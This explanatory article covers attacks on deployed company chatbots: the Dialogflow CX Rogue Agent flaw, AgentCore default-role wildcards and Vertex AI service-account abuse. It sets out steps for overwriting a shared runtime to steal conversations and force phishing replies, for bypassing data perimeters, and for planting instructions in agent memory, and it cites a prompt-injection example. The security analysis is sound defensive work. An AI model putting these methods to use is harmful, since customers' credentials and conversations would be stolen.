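# Security of deployed chatbots: how a compromised developer account can turn a company's bot into a phishing channel

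## How a company chatbot is built, who can change it and what an attacker could gain

A company chatbot is software that answers customers or staff in a chat window or over the phone. A large language model now usually writes the replies. The industry calls a deployed chatbot or voice assistant an agent, and many agents also call other software, for example to look up an order or open a support ticket. Companies commonly build and run their agents on an agent platform, a service such as Google's Dialogflow CX. Others buy a finished bot from a supplier that runs it for them.

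An edit right is permission to change a chatbot's instructions, code or connections. Someone needs this right, if only to correct wrong answers. Customers give these chatbots payment details, account numbers and medical questions, so an attacker who gained an edit right could use the chatbot to collect sensitive information.

Dialogflow CX is a convenient example because Google documents it closely and Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) demonstrates an attack on it. Working in their own cloud environment, researchers at Varonis, a security firm, used permission to edit one agent to take over others. Platforms differ, but most have some counterpart to each step.

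### The path of one message

According to Google Cloud's *Dialogflow CX Messenger*, a company adds the chat window to its website by pasting in a snippet of HTML. The snippet identifies the agent, which produces the replies, and loads a script from Google's servers. The company's web developers can change the page and the snippet, and Google can change the script. Anyone who can edit the agent can change what appears in the window without touching the website. The company may leave the window open to anyone or require users to sign in. If they sign in, the agent can call other software with each user's own access token, a digital key that lets its holder use a service without entering a password.

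The message then reaches the agent platform, which assembles a prompt, the full text that the language model will read. According to Google Cloud's *Playbooks*, the prompt starts with Google's own instructions and examples, which the company can neither see nor edit. It then includes descriptions of the tools the agent may use, the goal and instructions from the company's developers, copied word for word, some sample conversations, and the conversation so far. The platform rebuilds the prompt every turn, so once a changed instruction is live, it goes into every conversation that uses it.

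The model, which on this platform is from Google's Gemini series, takes all of that as input and produces a reply or a tool call. The company's developers choose the model in the agent's settings but cannot change how it works internally.

Google Cloud's *Code blocks* explains how developers can add their own Python code to an agent. This code can run each time before the model chooses its next action. It can read session details, call the agent's tools and replace the model's reply with exact wording set by the developer, which the customer sees in the same chat bubble. The code runs in a software environment, called a runtime, that Google operates and the company using the agent cannot see. The Hacker News, a security news site, concluded from Varonis' work that in such a setup, what looks like permission to edit content is permission to run code.

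To explain the bill, the agent contacts the phone company's billing system through a webhook, a web request that the platform sends to an address the developers have entered. According to Google Cloud, a standard request carries the values collected during the session, the customer's most recent recognised intention, her place in the conversation and, on some phone lines, her number. The platform attaches a credential so that the billing system can check that the request is genuine. This may be a username and password, an access token from an outside login service, or a token for a service account, which is an identity for software with its own permissions. The staff who run the billing system can read the requests and decide what it sends back.

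Developers can edit a webhook's address at any time. An attacker who changed it to their own server would receive the session data and perhaps a reusable credential. Security professionals call this exfiltration. MITRE's *Modify AI Agent Configuration*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, covers this kind of redirection, altered prompts and disabled safety settings.

The billing system's answer comes back by the same route, the model turns it into a sentence, and the customer reads it. The conversation is often stored as well. According to Google Cloud's *Conversation history*, Google keeps conversations for 365 days when the history feature is on, unless the phone company shortens the period. Anyone with permission to use the history tool can read whole conversations, search them for phrases that users typed and download up to 50 at a time, or larger batches by a separate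 route. Google Cloud's *Security settings* warns that Dialogflow redacts nothing, including card numbers, before storage if the developers have specified no security settings for the agent.

Google holds the stored copy and says it will access it only for customer support. According to Google Cloud's *Conversation history*, Google's support staff and engineers may get temporary access to Google-managed data in CX Agent Studio, another Google product for building agents, for debugging and maintenance. Google logs each access, and the customer can request the logs. An audit log records who read or changed what, and when. Companies need one for their own developers at least as much as for Google's staff.

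If the phone company had bought its bot from a supplier, the supplier's employees, rather than its own developers, would write the instructions, hold the credentials for the billing system and quite possibly store the transcripts. The phone company might have no list of these employees' names.

### Permission on one agent, permission on a project

Agents on Google's cloud belong to a project, which groups agents, data and permissions within a cloud account. Amazon's nearest equivalent is the account. A company might keep its billing, sales and internal helpdesk bots in one project simply because one team built all three.

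According to Google Cloud's *Access control*, a role granted on a project applies to every agent in it, but an administrator can add a condition that limits the role to a single agent. Some roles are narrower, such as one that covers only webhooks or only a particular conversation flow. The basic roles are broad. Whoever creates a project becomes its owner by default, with full access to all its agents. A project editor can change any agent, and a project viewer can read how every agent is set up.

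The principle of least privilege is to give each person or program only the permissions its task needs. It is tedious to apply, and people at the phone company who once had to fix something quickly will tend to have project-wide roles that nobody has revoked.

The harm an attacker can do with a compromised account depends on its reach, meaning the agents, conversations and systems it can affect. Reach depends on both the account's roles and what the agents share, so an administrator who checks only the list of roles can underestimate it. One group of security settings can govern several agents in a project, so anyone allowed to change that group could turn off redaction for all of them. If two agents use the same service account, control of either may give an attacker access to the same business systems. A shared runtime can make careful permissions completely ineffective, as Varonis demonstrated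 in Dialogflow before Google fixed the flaw.

### The attackers and their aims

Three kinds of people could plausibly misuse permission to edit a chatbot. The first is a dishonest insider, such as a developer who already has that permission. The second is an outsider who has stolen a developer's login. This intruder looks like the developer in the platform's records, at least until somebody notices a login from an unusual place or at an unusual hour. The third is an intruder at a chatbot supplier, who may get access to many client companies at once. In the attack on Salesloft's Drift application, intruders stole access tokens from Salesloft and used them to copy its customers' data from another company's platform.

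An attacker needs different permissions for different aims. Stealing stored conversations requires only permission to read the history. Following live conversations usually requires changing the agent's code or a webhook. An attacker who wants to speak as the bot may only need to add a sentence to its instructions, but the model then chooses the wording and might refuse. Custom code removes that uncertainty. Whether the attacker can reach other agents or business systems depends on what the agent shares and which credentials it can use.

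There are still some barriers. On Dialogflow, for instance, a developer needs separate permission to use a service account before attaching it to a webhook. An attacker who can only edit the agent would be limited to its existing connections, although a billing bot's connections could be enough.

An attacker who can speak as the bot can go beyond reading leaked data to phishing, which means tricking someone into handing over credentials or other secrets by posing as a trusted party. Transcripts contain only what customers chose to mention, but an attacker who controls the bot can use it to ask them for more.

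### How an edit right differs from prompt injection

Much of the public discussion of chatbot security concerns a different attack, prompt injection, in which text makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its owner's. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate with no access to the system hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. This can work because the model receives the recruiter's instructions and the CV as one run of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in division between instructions and data.

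David C doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection, and advises designers to limit what a model can do if an attack succeeds. Developers can still make injection harder by marking outside text as data or by training models to prioritize their owner's instructions.

These measures do nothing against someone who has permission to edit the bot, and the training may even help the attacker. The attacker's text sits in the part of the prompt reserved for the company's instructions, so a model trained to prioritize those instructions will prioritize the attacker's. An attack that uses custom code need not involve the model, and The Hacker News pointed out that the Rogue Agent demonstration did not touch it.

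Anyone who can type into a chat window, or get a model to read a document, can attempt prompt injection, but will probably fail several times before something works. Changing the chatbot itself is harder to start, because the attacker needs a login with edit rights. Once logged in, the attacker can affect every customer who uses the chatbot, with no trial and error over phrasing.

The two attacks are harder to tell apart when someone tampers with the material an agent consults. MITRE counts tampering with knowledge sources as a change to the agent's configuration. But an employee who can edit the help articles a bot reads may have no permission to change the bot itself, and text planted in an article would still have to fool the model. A company that reviews only its list of bot developers would miss that employee.

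### A password request inside a genuine chat

The standard advice about phishing is about email. People are taught to check the sender, hover over links and be suspicious of web addresses that are slightly wrong. These checks help them spot an impostor because an impostor usually has to write from an address that isn't the company's.

A tampered agent sends its messages through the company's real website. Suppose a customer visits her phone company's site and starts a chat. The address is correct, the connection is secure, and the chat window is the one she used last month. If the bot says it must confirm her identity before discussing her bill, the request seems reasonable because support staff routinely ask such questions. The attacker's code can read the conversation and wait to ask until the question fits.

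Verizon's annual study of security incidents, the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, uses "phishing" only for a message that an attacker sends without any further exchange, and "pretexting" for a live exchange in which the attacker builds a false story and responds to the victim. By these definitions, a hijacked chatbot is closer to pretexting. Verizon argues that the two need different training, because checking whether an email comes from outside does not help against a persuasive live conversation.

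The only warning sign left for the customer is the request itself. If a company never asks for passwords in chat and has told its customers so, they have reason to suspect a message that asks for one. Experiments on users' trust would be needed to show whether they would act on that suspicion.

### How often intruders use stolen credentials

Verizon's 2026 breach report gives some idea of how often attacks start with a stolen login. It covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, from incidents between 1 November 2024 and 31 October 2025. Almost a hundred contributors, including incident-response firms, police forces and insurance brokers, supplied anonymised cases, which Verizon sorts into a common set of categories. Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if it is confirmed that an unauthorised party obtained data.

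Excluding breaches caused by mistakes or insider misuse, credential abuse was the first known step in 13% of breaches, down from 22% the year before. Part of the drop is due to a change in method. Verizon now counts pretexting as a separate way in, and under the old method the new figure would be 16%. Exploiting software vulnerabilities is now the most common first step, at 31%. But intruders abused credentials at some point in 39% of the breaches, more than any other method Verizon tracks this way. The 39% figure is probably more relevant to chatbots, since an intruder may well get in through an unpatched server and only later find a developer's login.

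The figures for the other attackers are less precise. Insiders were involved in 12% of breaches, but this includes honest errors. Third parties were involved in 48%, up from 30% a year earlier, but Verizon counts flaws in a vendor's software as well as intrusions at the vendor. The breaches also aren't a random sample. Verizon gathered more data in bulk this year from ransomware and extortion campaigns, which must affect the mix of breaches.

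Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), based on more than 500,000 hours of the security firm's own investigations in 2025, shows a roughly similar pattern, with exploits first at 32%. SecurityWeek reported that stolen credentials came to 9%, just behind phishing at 11%.

These percentages cover breaches of every kind, and logins to agent platforms can only be a small part of them. But the conditions that make a stolen login useful are fairly common. In one set of cloud data that Verizon examined, 37% of organisations had an administrator account on rented cloud infrastructure with multi-factor authentication (the second check at login) switched off, so an intruder would need only the password to get in.

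## Google Dialogflow CX: how edit access to one chatbot reached the others

Until June 2026, an account that could edit one Dialogflow CX agent could take control of others in the same project, read their conversations and write their replies. An intruder who stole a developer's login could therefore have reached agents that the developer had no permission to edit. Varonis discovered the flaw, reported it to Google in November 2025 and named it Rogue Agent. A researcher demonstrated the flaw, but neither Varonis nor Google knows of a real attack that used it.

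### Playbooks and Code Blocks

A playbook is the part of a Dialogflow agent where developers write the agent's instructions, mostly in ordinary prose. A restaurant's developers might write that the model should take the customer's order and then call an action named "place order". An agent can have several playbooks, such as one for billing questions and another for troubleshooting.

A Code Block, which is Python code that the developer types into the playbook, can carry out the "place order" action. Google introduced Code Blocks on 24 April 2025 to give developers better control over playbooks, according to Google Cloud's *Dialogflow release notes*. Some functions in a Code Block run when the model calls them. The model receives a description of each of these functions and its inputs, but not the code. Other functions, called triggers, run automatically at fixed moments, such as when a playbook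 starts or just before the model picks its next action. The model cannot see or call triggers.

Triggers are useful when, for example, a company must give customers a legal notice word for word and can't rely on a language model to get it right every time.

Developers needed the dialogflow.playbooks.update permission to write or change a Code Block. The same permission covered the playbook's text, because the code is part of the playbook, and many people would have used it just to correct opening hours or reword a greeting. An administrator who gave it to a copywriter also allowed the copywriter to run Python on Google's servers, even though the permission sounds like a right to edit text.

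Playbooks are older than Code Blocks, so people who could already edit playbooks in April 2025 presumably gained the ability to run code when Google launched the feature, without any administrator changing their roles.

None of the narrow ready-made roles in Google Cloud's agent console covers playbooks alone. Unless an administrator built a custom role, someone who needed to fix a playbook would probably have received a role covering the whole agent. The single permission that the attack required therefore probably came with others, and more people may have held it than an administrator would guess.

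Google's documentation describes limits on the code, but Varonis found no restrictions when it checked what the code could actually do. According to Google Cloud, a Code Block cannot contact outside servers directly or contain objects that store data. Google Cloud's *Code block system library* lists only three outside libraries that developers can import. A security reviewer who read these pages could reasonably have concluded that the code ran in a tightly restricted environment.

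### One runtime for the whole project

Code Blocks ran on Cloud Run, Google's service for running programs in containers, which package a program with the files it needs. Varonis found that all agents using Code Blocks in the same project shared one Cloud Run environment, which made the service simpler to operate.

Cloud Run isolates containers from one another, and Google Cloud describes several layers of separation between them. But these layers do not separate code inside the same container, where Varonis found no effective barrier between the agents.

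To run a Code Block, a Google file added the developer's code to the end of some setup code and ran the two as one program. The setup code defined the data and functions that a Code Block could use, including the conversation history. According to Google Cloud, this history includes the messages on both sides, the agent's calls to other software and the data those calls returned. A billing agent's history could therefore contain details from the billing system that the model had left out of its reply. The setup code also gave access to the session details and to a function named "respond", which sends users the developer's own wording.

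Developers have legitimate uses for all of these. The flaw was that a developer's code could alter the file that ran it, because the runtime allowed programs to change files and the code ran under a user with enough privileges to change even system files. A Code Block from one agent could therefore replace Google's file with an attacker's version, which would then run every Code Block in the shared runtime, whichever agent it belonged to. The attacker's version could read each conversation, send a copy to the attacker and answer the user.

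A developer's edit access could be limited to one chatbot, but anyone with that access could replace a shared component that handled messages for all the chatbots.

Varonis reports that the attack required permission on only one agent, so restricting an account to a single agent would not have prevented it. The restriction limited which playbook the account could edit, but not what the code did once it was running.

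The customer also could not have seen the replacement in Dialogflow's console, which displays the Code Blocks that developers have configured but not the attacker's file. That file would have kept running even after the Code Block that installed it had disappeared from the console. Google's logging service recorded that somebody had updated a playbook, but not the overwrite or the added code, which is why The Hacker News describes the attack as hard, though not impossible, for a customer to detect.

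Varonis describes the malicious code as persistent, but it is unclear how long it would have lasted. According to Google Cloud, a Cloud Run container keeps its files in memory and loses any changes when that running copy, or instance, stops. By default, Cloud Run starts more instances when traffic rises and keeps an idle one for no more than 15 minutes. If Google ran the Code Block service on these settings, the attacker's file would have been lost after at most 15 minutes without traffic, and during busy periods some users would have reached a new instance that still had Google's original file. Google may well have configured its own service differently, and Varonis does not discuss this. An attacker who still had the login could have reinstalled the file, but each attempt would have left another playbook update in the log.

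### A false request to log in again

Suppose a phone company keeps its sales, billing and internal helpdesk agents in one project, and all three use Code Blocks. An intruder steals the login of a contractor who has permission to edit only the sales agent, then uses that agent to replace the shared file.

A customer opens the chat on the phone company's website to ask why her bill has gone up. She types her account number and question to the billing agent, which the contractor has no permission to edit. The billing agent has a trigger that runs before each of the model's decisions, so the conversation passes through the shared runtime, where the attacker's file sends a copy to an outside server. The customer doesn't notice this, and the model looks up her bill and correctly explains that a discount has ended.

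She asks whether she can have the discount back. This time the attacker's file acts before the model does, using the "respond" function to tell her that her session has expired and that she needs to enter her email address and password to continue. Varonis describes false requests like this, made to look like a legitimate prompt to log in again. According to Google Cloud, a forced reply normally ends the agent's turn, and the agent then waits for the user. So the chat pauses at the password request, as it would after any other question.

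Nadia has some reason to believe it, because the agent has just given her accurate information about her bill, and websites do log people out. She types her password, which becomes part of the conversation history, and the attacker's file copies out that history the next time it runs. The model may then answer her question about the discount.

Matthew Radolec of Varonis said attackers could have tricked users into sharing passwords, insurance information or financial data for use in later attacks (Axios, *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations*).

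Nadia's phone company had not given the contractor access to the billing agent, so if the company later investigated the theft by listing everyone who could edit that agent, the contractor would not be on the list. Varonis tested only the software, so its demonstration does not show how many customers would have typed their passwords.

### Why safeguards in the model would not have stopped the message

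AI developers train language models to refuse some harmful requests, and a well-trained model might refuse an instruction to collect customers' passwords, but in Nadia's case the model received no such instruction. Google Cloud describes forced actions, including forced replies, as bypassing the step in which the model normally selects what to do next. The sentence about her expired session went from the attacker's file to the chat window without the model writing any of it.

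A company can also turn on protections around the model. Google Cloud's *Agent settings* describes a prompt security check, which uses an extra call to a language model to decide whether a user's message is malicious and rejects it if so. Nadia's messages are innocent, so the check has no reason to reject them. Safety filters check for hate speech, dangerous content, sexually explicit material and harassment. A polite request for a password does not clearly fit any of those categories.

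As Google describes its banned phrases feature, banning the word "password" would not stop a forced reply from asking for a password. The ban covers the prompt and the responses that the model generates, and a forced reply is neither. Google's page does not discuss forced replies, though, so Dialogflow may conceivably check them as well.

The next prompt includes the conversation so far, so the request for a password would probably appear there as one of the model's own messages. The model might then warn Nadia that she should not have shared her password, or a banned phrase might make its reply fail. Either would come too late, because the trigger runs before the model and the attacker's file would already have copied the password.

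Stopping a forced message would require checking the finished text after all the developer's code had run, in a place that code could not alter. The check would need rules for what each agent is allowed to ask. A rule against asking for passwords could be simple, since most companies don't need to collect them in a chat. Account numbers and dates of birth would be harder, because a real billing agent may ask for them every day, and an attacker who could ask only for those could still collect a good deal.

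### Open internet access and exposed tokens

Some companies also use Google's VPC Service Controls to draw a perimeter around chosen cloud services and prevent data from leaving it. According to Google Cloud's *Using VPC Service Controls*, when Dialogflow is inside the perimeter, neither the agent's data nor the messages in its conversations can get out. The perimeter also blocks webhooks, except those to certain services inside it or on a private network connection. This stops an attacker from using the simplest way to exfiltrate an agent's data, which is to point a webhook at an outside server.

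Code Blocks bypassed this barrier. Varonis found that the Code Blocks runtime sat outside the customer's perimeter and had unrestricted internet access. The researchers used a preinstalled library to send data from a protected agent to an external server, and they could receive data in return. An attacker could have used this return path to send new commands to the code without logging in to Dialogflow again.

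Google's page on the perimeter lists some limitations, such as that integrations can connect outside applications to an agent whether or not the agent is inside the perimeter. The list does not include Code Blocks. A security team that read the page carefully would still have believed that a Code Block could not send conversations out, particularly because the guide to Code Blocks ruled out direct contact with other servers.

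According to The Hacker News, exploiting this weakness did not require replacing the shared file. Someone who could edit only the billing agent could have used it to copy that agent's conversations to an outside server. This may have been the more worrying discovery for a company that had set up a perimeter, since it bypassed a control designed to prevent such copying.

The other weakness let customers' code obtain access tokens for a Google service account. A Cloud Run program can contact a metadata server, an internal address that provides information about the program's environment. According to Google Cloud, the program can also use this server to get tokens for the service account it runs under. This is normal and convenient when a company runs its own code, because the program doesn't need a stored password. In the Code Block runtime, however, customers supplied the code and the service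 account belonged to Google. Varonis queried the metadata server from a Code Block and received working credentials for Google's account.

The account had few privileges, so the direct risk was small. Varonis calls the exposure a serious architectural flaw because an attacker could have gained more access inside Google's own project if Google had given the account more privileges. That criticism is fair, but the harm is hypothetical. Customers could not have fixed the problem themselves because they did not control the account.

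### The fixes and the missing CVE number

Varonis reported its findings through Google's Vulnerability Reward Program, which rewards outside researchers for disclosing security problems. Google released a partial fix in April 2026 and completed it in June. Varonis's report, published on 7 July 2026, does not specify what each update fixed. If the flaw was present when Google launched Code Blocks, it lasted about 14 months, and Google knew about it for roughly half of that time.

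Rogue Agent has no CVE number, the public identifier that security teams use to track a vulnerability. In late 2024, as Kovacs reported in *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities*, Google said it would assign these numbers to critical flaws in its cloud products, even when customers had nothing to install, and publish advisories for them. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* include one such flaw from July 2026, which affected code repositories in BigQuery and two other services, with a CVE number and a note that customers need do nothing. The bulletins from late February to early August 2026 don't mention Dialogflow CX.

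Varonis considers Rogue Agent critical. Google may have rated it lower because an attacker first needed edit access. That can't be the only reason, because a separate Dialogflow CX flaw, in the function for importing playbooks, also required a logged-in user with particular roles and did receive a CVE number, as shown by NVD's *CVE-2026-4764 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. Perhaps Google saw the import flaw as worse because it could have let an attacker take over a whole cloud project, including anything else the company kept there.

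A company that relied on CVE numbers or Google's bulletins would not have learned of Rogue Agent. Google Cloud's release notes for April 2026 list no Dialogflow fix either. A customer's security team would have had to learn of it from Varonis' report or the news coverage.

The technical details of the attack come from one source, Varonis. eWeek's *Google Dialogflow CX Flaw Shows AI Chatbots Need Stronger Access Controls* (2026) found no CVE number or separate Google advisory, and advised attributing the attack's workings and its effect on other agents to Varonis. SecurityWeek's *Google Dialogflow CX Bug Allowed Attackers to Hijack AI Conversations* gives the same sequence of steps, but it summarizes Varonis' findings and adds no test of its own. Google acknowledged an issue and spent months fixing it, so it is hard to doubt that the flaw was real, but its statement did not confirm each step.

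### Was it a catastrophic breach of trust?

Varonis wrote that the flaw "represented a catastrophic breach of trust" for organisations relying on Dialogflow CX. The company sells security monitoring, and its report ends by recommending products of that kind and offering a demonstration. This commercial interest is a reason to be wary of the word "catastrophic", but not of the technical findings.

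The attacker first needed permission to edit one chatbot. The Hacker News concludes that this limits the realistic attacker to a malicious insider or someone using a compromised developer account. This makes an attack on any one company much less likely, but breaches often involve stolen logins, so the requirement is only partly reassuring.

A better objection, in some ways, is that the edit right was already dangerous. Somebody who could change the billing agent's Code Blocks could make that agent ask for passwords without exploiting any flaw, because forcing a reply is a documented feature. Rogue Agent added access to other agents, a way past the data perimeter and a hiding place that the customer could not inspect. Those are large additions, but they are all that Google's fix removed. Varonis advises customers to review their existing Code Blocks, so the feature is evidently still in use,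 and a developer with an edit right can presumably still decide what that one agent tells its users.

Varonis also slightly overstates the reach when it writes that attackers could take control of every agent in a project. By its own account, the shared runtime served only agents that used Code Blocks, so an agent without them would never have run the attacker's file. The runtime was also shared only within a project, and Varonis does not claim to have reached another company's agents.

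Nobody has published a figure for how many companies were exposed. The number must be far smaller than the 80% of Fortune 500 companies that Varonis says actively use AI agents, because that figure covers agents of every kind on every platform. Code Blocks were an optional feature of one platform and were barely seven months old when Varonis reported the flaw.

So the damage would have depended heavily on how a company had arranged its agents. If it had a single public chatbot, an intruder would have gained little from the flaw beyond what edit access already allowed, except better concealment and a way through the perimeter if there was one. But a health insurer, for example, might have let an outside marketing agency edit a clinic-finder bot in the same project as its claims agent. If both bots used Code Blocks, one stolen password at the agency could have exposed patients' conversations,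 and the insurer would have had no reason to suspect the agency. "Catastrophic" seems about right for that insurer but too strong for the typical customer.

### Google's statement and the advice to audit

A Google Cloud spokesperson told Axios that Google had fully mitigated the issue and knew of no indication that any customer had been compromised. "No customer action is required," the spokesperson added. Varonis, however, recommends that customers check past playbook updates for suspicious changes, and it presents this as Google's recommendation too.

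The two can be reconciled. Google repaired its own servers, so customers have nothing to install, which is probably what the spokesperson meant. But the June 2026 repair could not undo earlier harm, such as the theft of a password in February. eWeek similarly suggests that companies with sensitive chatbots may still want to check for unauthorised playbook changes made before the fix.

The absence of known attacks is weaker evidence that none happened than it would be for a flaw that leaves clear traces. Varonis could see only its own environment, and customers' logs did not record the overwrite. Google operated the runtime and was best placed to look for tampering, but its spokesperson did not tell Axios what the company had examined or how far back its records went. It still seems unlikely that anyone exploited the flaw, given how new the feature was and how much access an attacker needed.

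For a company that had Code Blocks before June 2026, an audit mostly means checking the logs for playbook updates that nobody on the team can explain. The logs show which account changed a playbook but not exactly what it changed, so a suspicious entry would identify a developer's account to investigate but would not prove that anyone had tampered with the runtime. Because the agents shared a runtime, the investigation would have to cover conversations with every agent in the project that used Code Blocks, including agents that the developer had no permission to edit.

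## Amazon Bedrock AgentCore and Google Cloud: default permissions shared between agents

Rogue Agent worked because several Dialogflow agents shared a runtime. Separate runtimes would have stopped it, but they don't help if each agent has permission to open the others' data. Amazon's agent platform, Bedrock AgentCore, separates its runtimes well. According to AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime*, the platform runs each user session in its own small virtual machine and shuts it down afterwards.

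In April 2026 Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated that one AgentCore agent could access another's conversations. Amazon's own setup tool had given the agent this permission, so the researchers didn't have to break out of a virtual machine. They attacked their own agents and report no real attack of this kind.

### What an asterisk does in a permission

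The AgentCore starter toolkit is a command-line program that developers use to set up agents. AWS's September 2025 tutorial, *Get started with the Amazon Bedrock AgentCore starter toolkit*, shows how to turn a file of code into a running agent with two commands. During setup, the toolkit creates an execution role, which is the set of permissions the agent runs with. The role is roughly equivalent to a service account on Google Cloud.

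Each permission in a role specifies an action and the resources it applies to. Suppose the phone company builds its chatbots on AgentCore and lets its sales agent "read memory" on "memory/sales" (real names are longer). The sales agent can look up its own past conversations, but a request for "memory/billing" fails. If the permission covers "memory/\*" instead, both requests succeed, because the asterisk matches any name. If the company launches a complaints agent next year, the sales agent will be able to read that agent's memory too, without any change to its role.

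Wildcards are convenient in a setup tool because an agent with broad permissions rarely fails on its first run. Developers trying out a product for an afternoon probably want this convenience.

### What the default role allowed

Unit 42 found wildcards on four things: conversation memory, other agents, code interpreters and software images.

Memory is probably the most sensitive of these for customers. AgentCore stores past conversations so that an agent can continue them later, and the default role let any agent in the account read or change any other agent's records. In *AgentCore or AgentSore*, Torkura (2026) reproduced the attack for the security firm Mitigant, using an attacking agent and a victim agent in one account. A single request returned the victim agent's conversation history, including support chats, identity-verification data and credentials for other software. The victim agent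 was created for the test, so the data presumably did not belong to real customers.

Torkura's attacking agent then planted an instruction in the victim's memory. AgentCore condenses conversations into longer-lasting notes, and it condensed the planted text too, so the instruction carried over into later sessions. An attacker could try this on the phone company's billing agent to make it ask customers for passwords, though the model might not follow the planted text.

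The default role also let any agent send requests to any other. An attacker who controlled the sales agent could use it to ask the billing agent about a customer's account, and the billing agent would look up the answer using its own permissions and send it back. This would work even if the company had denied the sales agent direct access to the billing system.

A code interpreter is a separate environment where an agent runs code it has written. Each interpreter has its own role, so code in it runs with the interpreter's permissions rather than the agent's. An agent's default role let it use every interpreter in the account. Torkura notes that an attacker gains permissions this way only if an interpreter has permissions that the agent lacks.

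A software image is a packaged copy of a program and the files it needs. With the default role, an agent could download any image in the account, including images of software unrelated to chatbots. These images can contain source code and internal files. Unit 42 considers this access perhaps its most critical finding.

### Why the memory identifier gave little protection

The role's wildcard covered every memory store, but an attacker also needed the identifier of the store they wanted to open. In Unit 42's test, the identifier was the agent's name followed by ten random-looking characters. If each character can be any uppercase letter, lowercase letter or digit, there are 62<sup>10</sup> possibilities, or about 840 quadrillion. Trying them all at a million guesses a second would take roughly 27,000 years.

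An agent needs its own memory identifier, and Unit 42 found the billing agent's in a configuration file inside its software image. The default role allowed any agent to download that image, so the attacker could read the identifier instead of guessing it and then use it to open the billing agent's memory.

A reviewer who checked each permission separately could easily have missed this, because access to images looks like a risk to source code, and access to memory looks tolerable if the identifiers can't be guessed.

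Removing the identifier from the image would have helped, and Torkura recommends supplying it only when the agent runs. But even then, an identifier is a poor substitute for a permission check. It is meant to locate a memory store, so it tends to appear in settings and logs that people don't guard as they would a password.

### An attacker without a developer's login

The default role mattered less to an intruder who had stolen a toolkit developer's login. According to the toolkit's guide, AWS's *Runtime Permissions*, developers using the toolkit needed a ready-made policy that gave them full access to AgentCore, so the intruder could presumably have reached the other agents directly.

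The role mattered more if the attacker controlled an agent but had no such login. For instance, the phone company might let a contractor change the sales agent's code while an automated system deploys each new version, so the contractor needs no cloud account. But AWS warns that any code inside an agent's virtual machine can obtain the credentials of its execution role, so the contractor's code could do anything the role allowed. An attacker who exploited a bug in the sales agent's code could do the same.

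A company could therefore strictly limit its staff's access and still leave its agents with too much. AWS advises customers in its security guidance to give an agent no more privileges than the people or programs that can call it. A public sales agent takes questions from anyone, so by that standard it should be able to do very little.

### Amazon's warning and its earlier tutorial

Unit 42 reported the problem on 17 November 2025, and AWS clarified its position on 28 January 2026. The AWS security team told Unit 42 that the automatically created roles do not follow the principle of least privilege and "should never be used in a production system", meaning one that serves real users. AWS also added a warning to its documentation that the roles are for development and testing.

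The September 2025 tutorial, however, made it natural to assume that the whole default setup was ready for customers. It recommended the default way of deploying an agent and labelled it "Suitable for production". That label was about where the toolkit built and ran the agent, not about its permissions, and AgentCore was still a preview release. But the tutorial also told developers to accept the default values, which included the automatic role, and put the option of supplying their own under advanced settings.

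The toolkit's guide might not have corrected that impression. The sample role in a version from June 2026 includes the wildcard for software images, but no permissions for memory, code interpreters or other agents. A developer who checked the sample instead of the role in their own account would have missed three of the four wildcards that Unit 42 found. The guide does advise developers to narrow access before production, and gives images as one example.

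AWS now recommends a newer program, the AgentCore CLI, and in mid-2026 it gave a similar warning about the permissions this program creates. The current (December 2026) version of AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* still tells customers to use broad deployment permissions only for development and testing. Its sample role for an agent that runs from a software image no longer gives access to other agents' memory, but still covers every image repository in the account. A customer who copied the role would fix the most serious part of the problem Unit 42 found but leave the images exposed.

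Customers can also protect the memory itself by attaching an access policy to the memory store. Classmethod's *\[Small Talk\] I tried the Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory* describes a March 2026 test of this new option. The tester used the option to refuse every role except a named one on a store that the toolkit had created.

Past misuse of a default role may be hard to detect, because Torkura found that AWS's audit log doesn't record when agent memory is read or changed unless the customer turns on an additional kind of logging.

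### Vertex AI: the default service account

Google Cloud had a similar problem on Vertex AI, a platform separate from Dialogflow where developers build agents in code and run them on a service named Agent Engine. By default, an agent there acts through a service account that Google creates and manages for the whole project. Google calls such an account a "service agent", although it is not a chatbot.

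In March 2026, Unit 42 researcher Ofir Shaty and his colleagues disclosed what an attacker could do with this account (The Hacker News, 2026). Unit 42's *Double Agents* describes how the researchers deployed an agent with a malicious tool that obtained the service account's credentials when someone used the agent. The credentials let them read everything in the project's Cloud Storage, Google's file storage service.

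Cloud Storage is a general-purpose service, so a company might keep call recordings or customer records there that no chatbot was meant to access. The service account could read all of them.

The credentials also let the researchers download Google's own images of the software behind Agent Engine, which an ordinary customer account could not open. Google told them that separate controls prevent the service account from altering the images in use, so an attacker could not have used the account to plant code in other customers' agents.

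The service account's access tokens were also broad enough in principle to cover Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, and customers could not narrow them. Unit 42 did not read anyone's email, and an agent would still have needed permission to use those services, which Google does not grant by default.

The demonstration began with an agent that the researchers had built themselves, so it did not show how an attacker would get malicious code into a company's existing agent. Shparaga and Hasson (2026), of the security firm XM Cyber, had shown a way to do this two months earlier in *Double Agent*. They used permission to update a Vertex AI agent to hide their own code in a currency conversion tool. The code would have run the next time anyone used the tool, whether the attacker or a customer.

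Their code ran with the default service account and gave them access to chat sessions, agent memories and stored files across the project. They had started with no permission to read any of these. Security researchers call this a confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its extensive privileges on behalf of someone who has few.

As with Rogue Agent, a person who could edit one agent could read conversations with the others. The account could also change stored memories, but the finding did not give the researchers Rogue Agent's ability to insert exact wording into another agent's live chat.

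Google told Shparaga and Hasson that the service was "working as intended" but passed their report to the product team. After Unit 42's report, Google revised its documentation to explain more clearly how Vertex AI uses these accounts. It also recommended that customers replace the default account with their own, limited to the permissions the agent needs. Google has since changed how developers deploy such agents, and Unit 42 notes that its demonstration code may no longer work.

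### Two flaws in Dialogflow's use of its service account

Dialogflow also has a Google-managed service account for each project. Researchers reported two ways for someone with limited editing rights to use that account, and Google treated both as vulnerabilities and fixed them.

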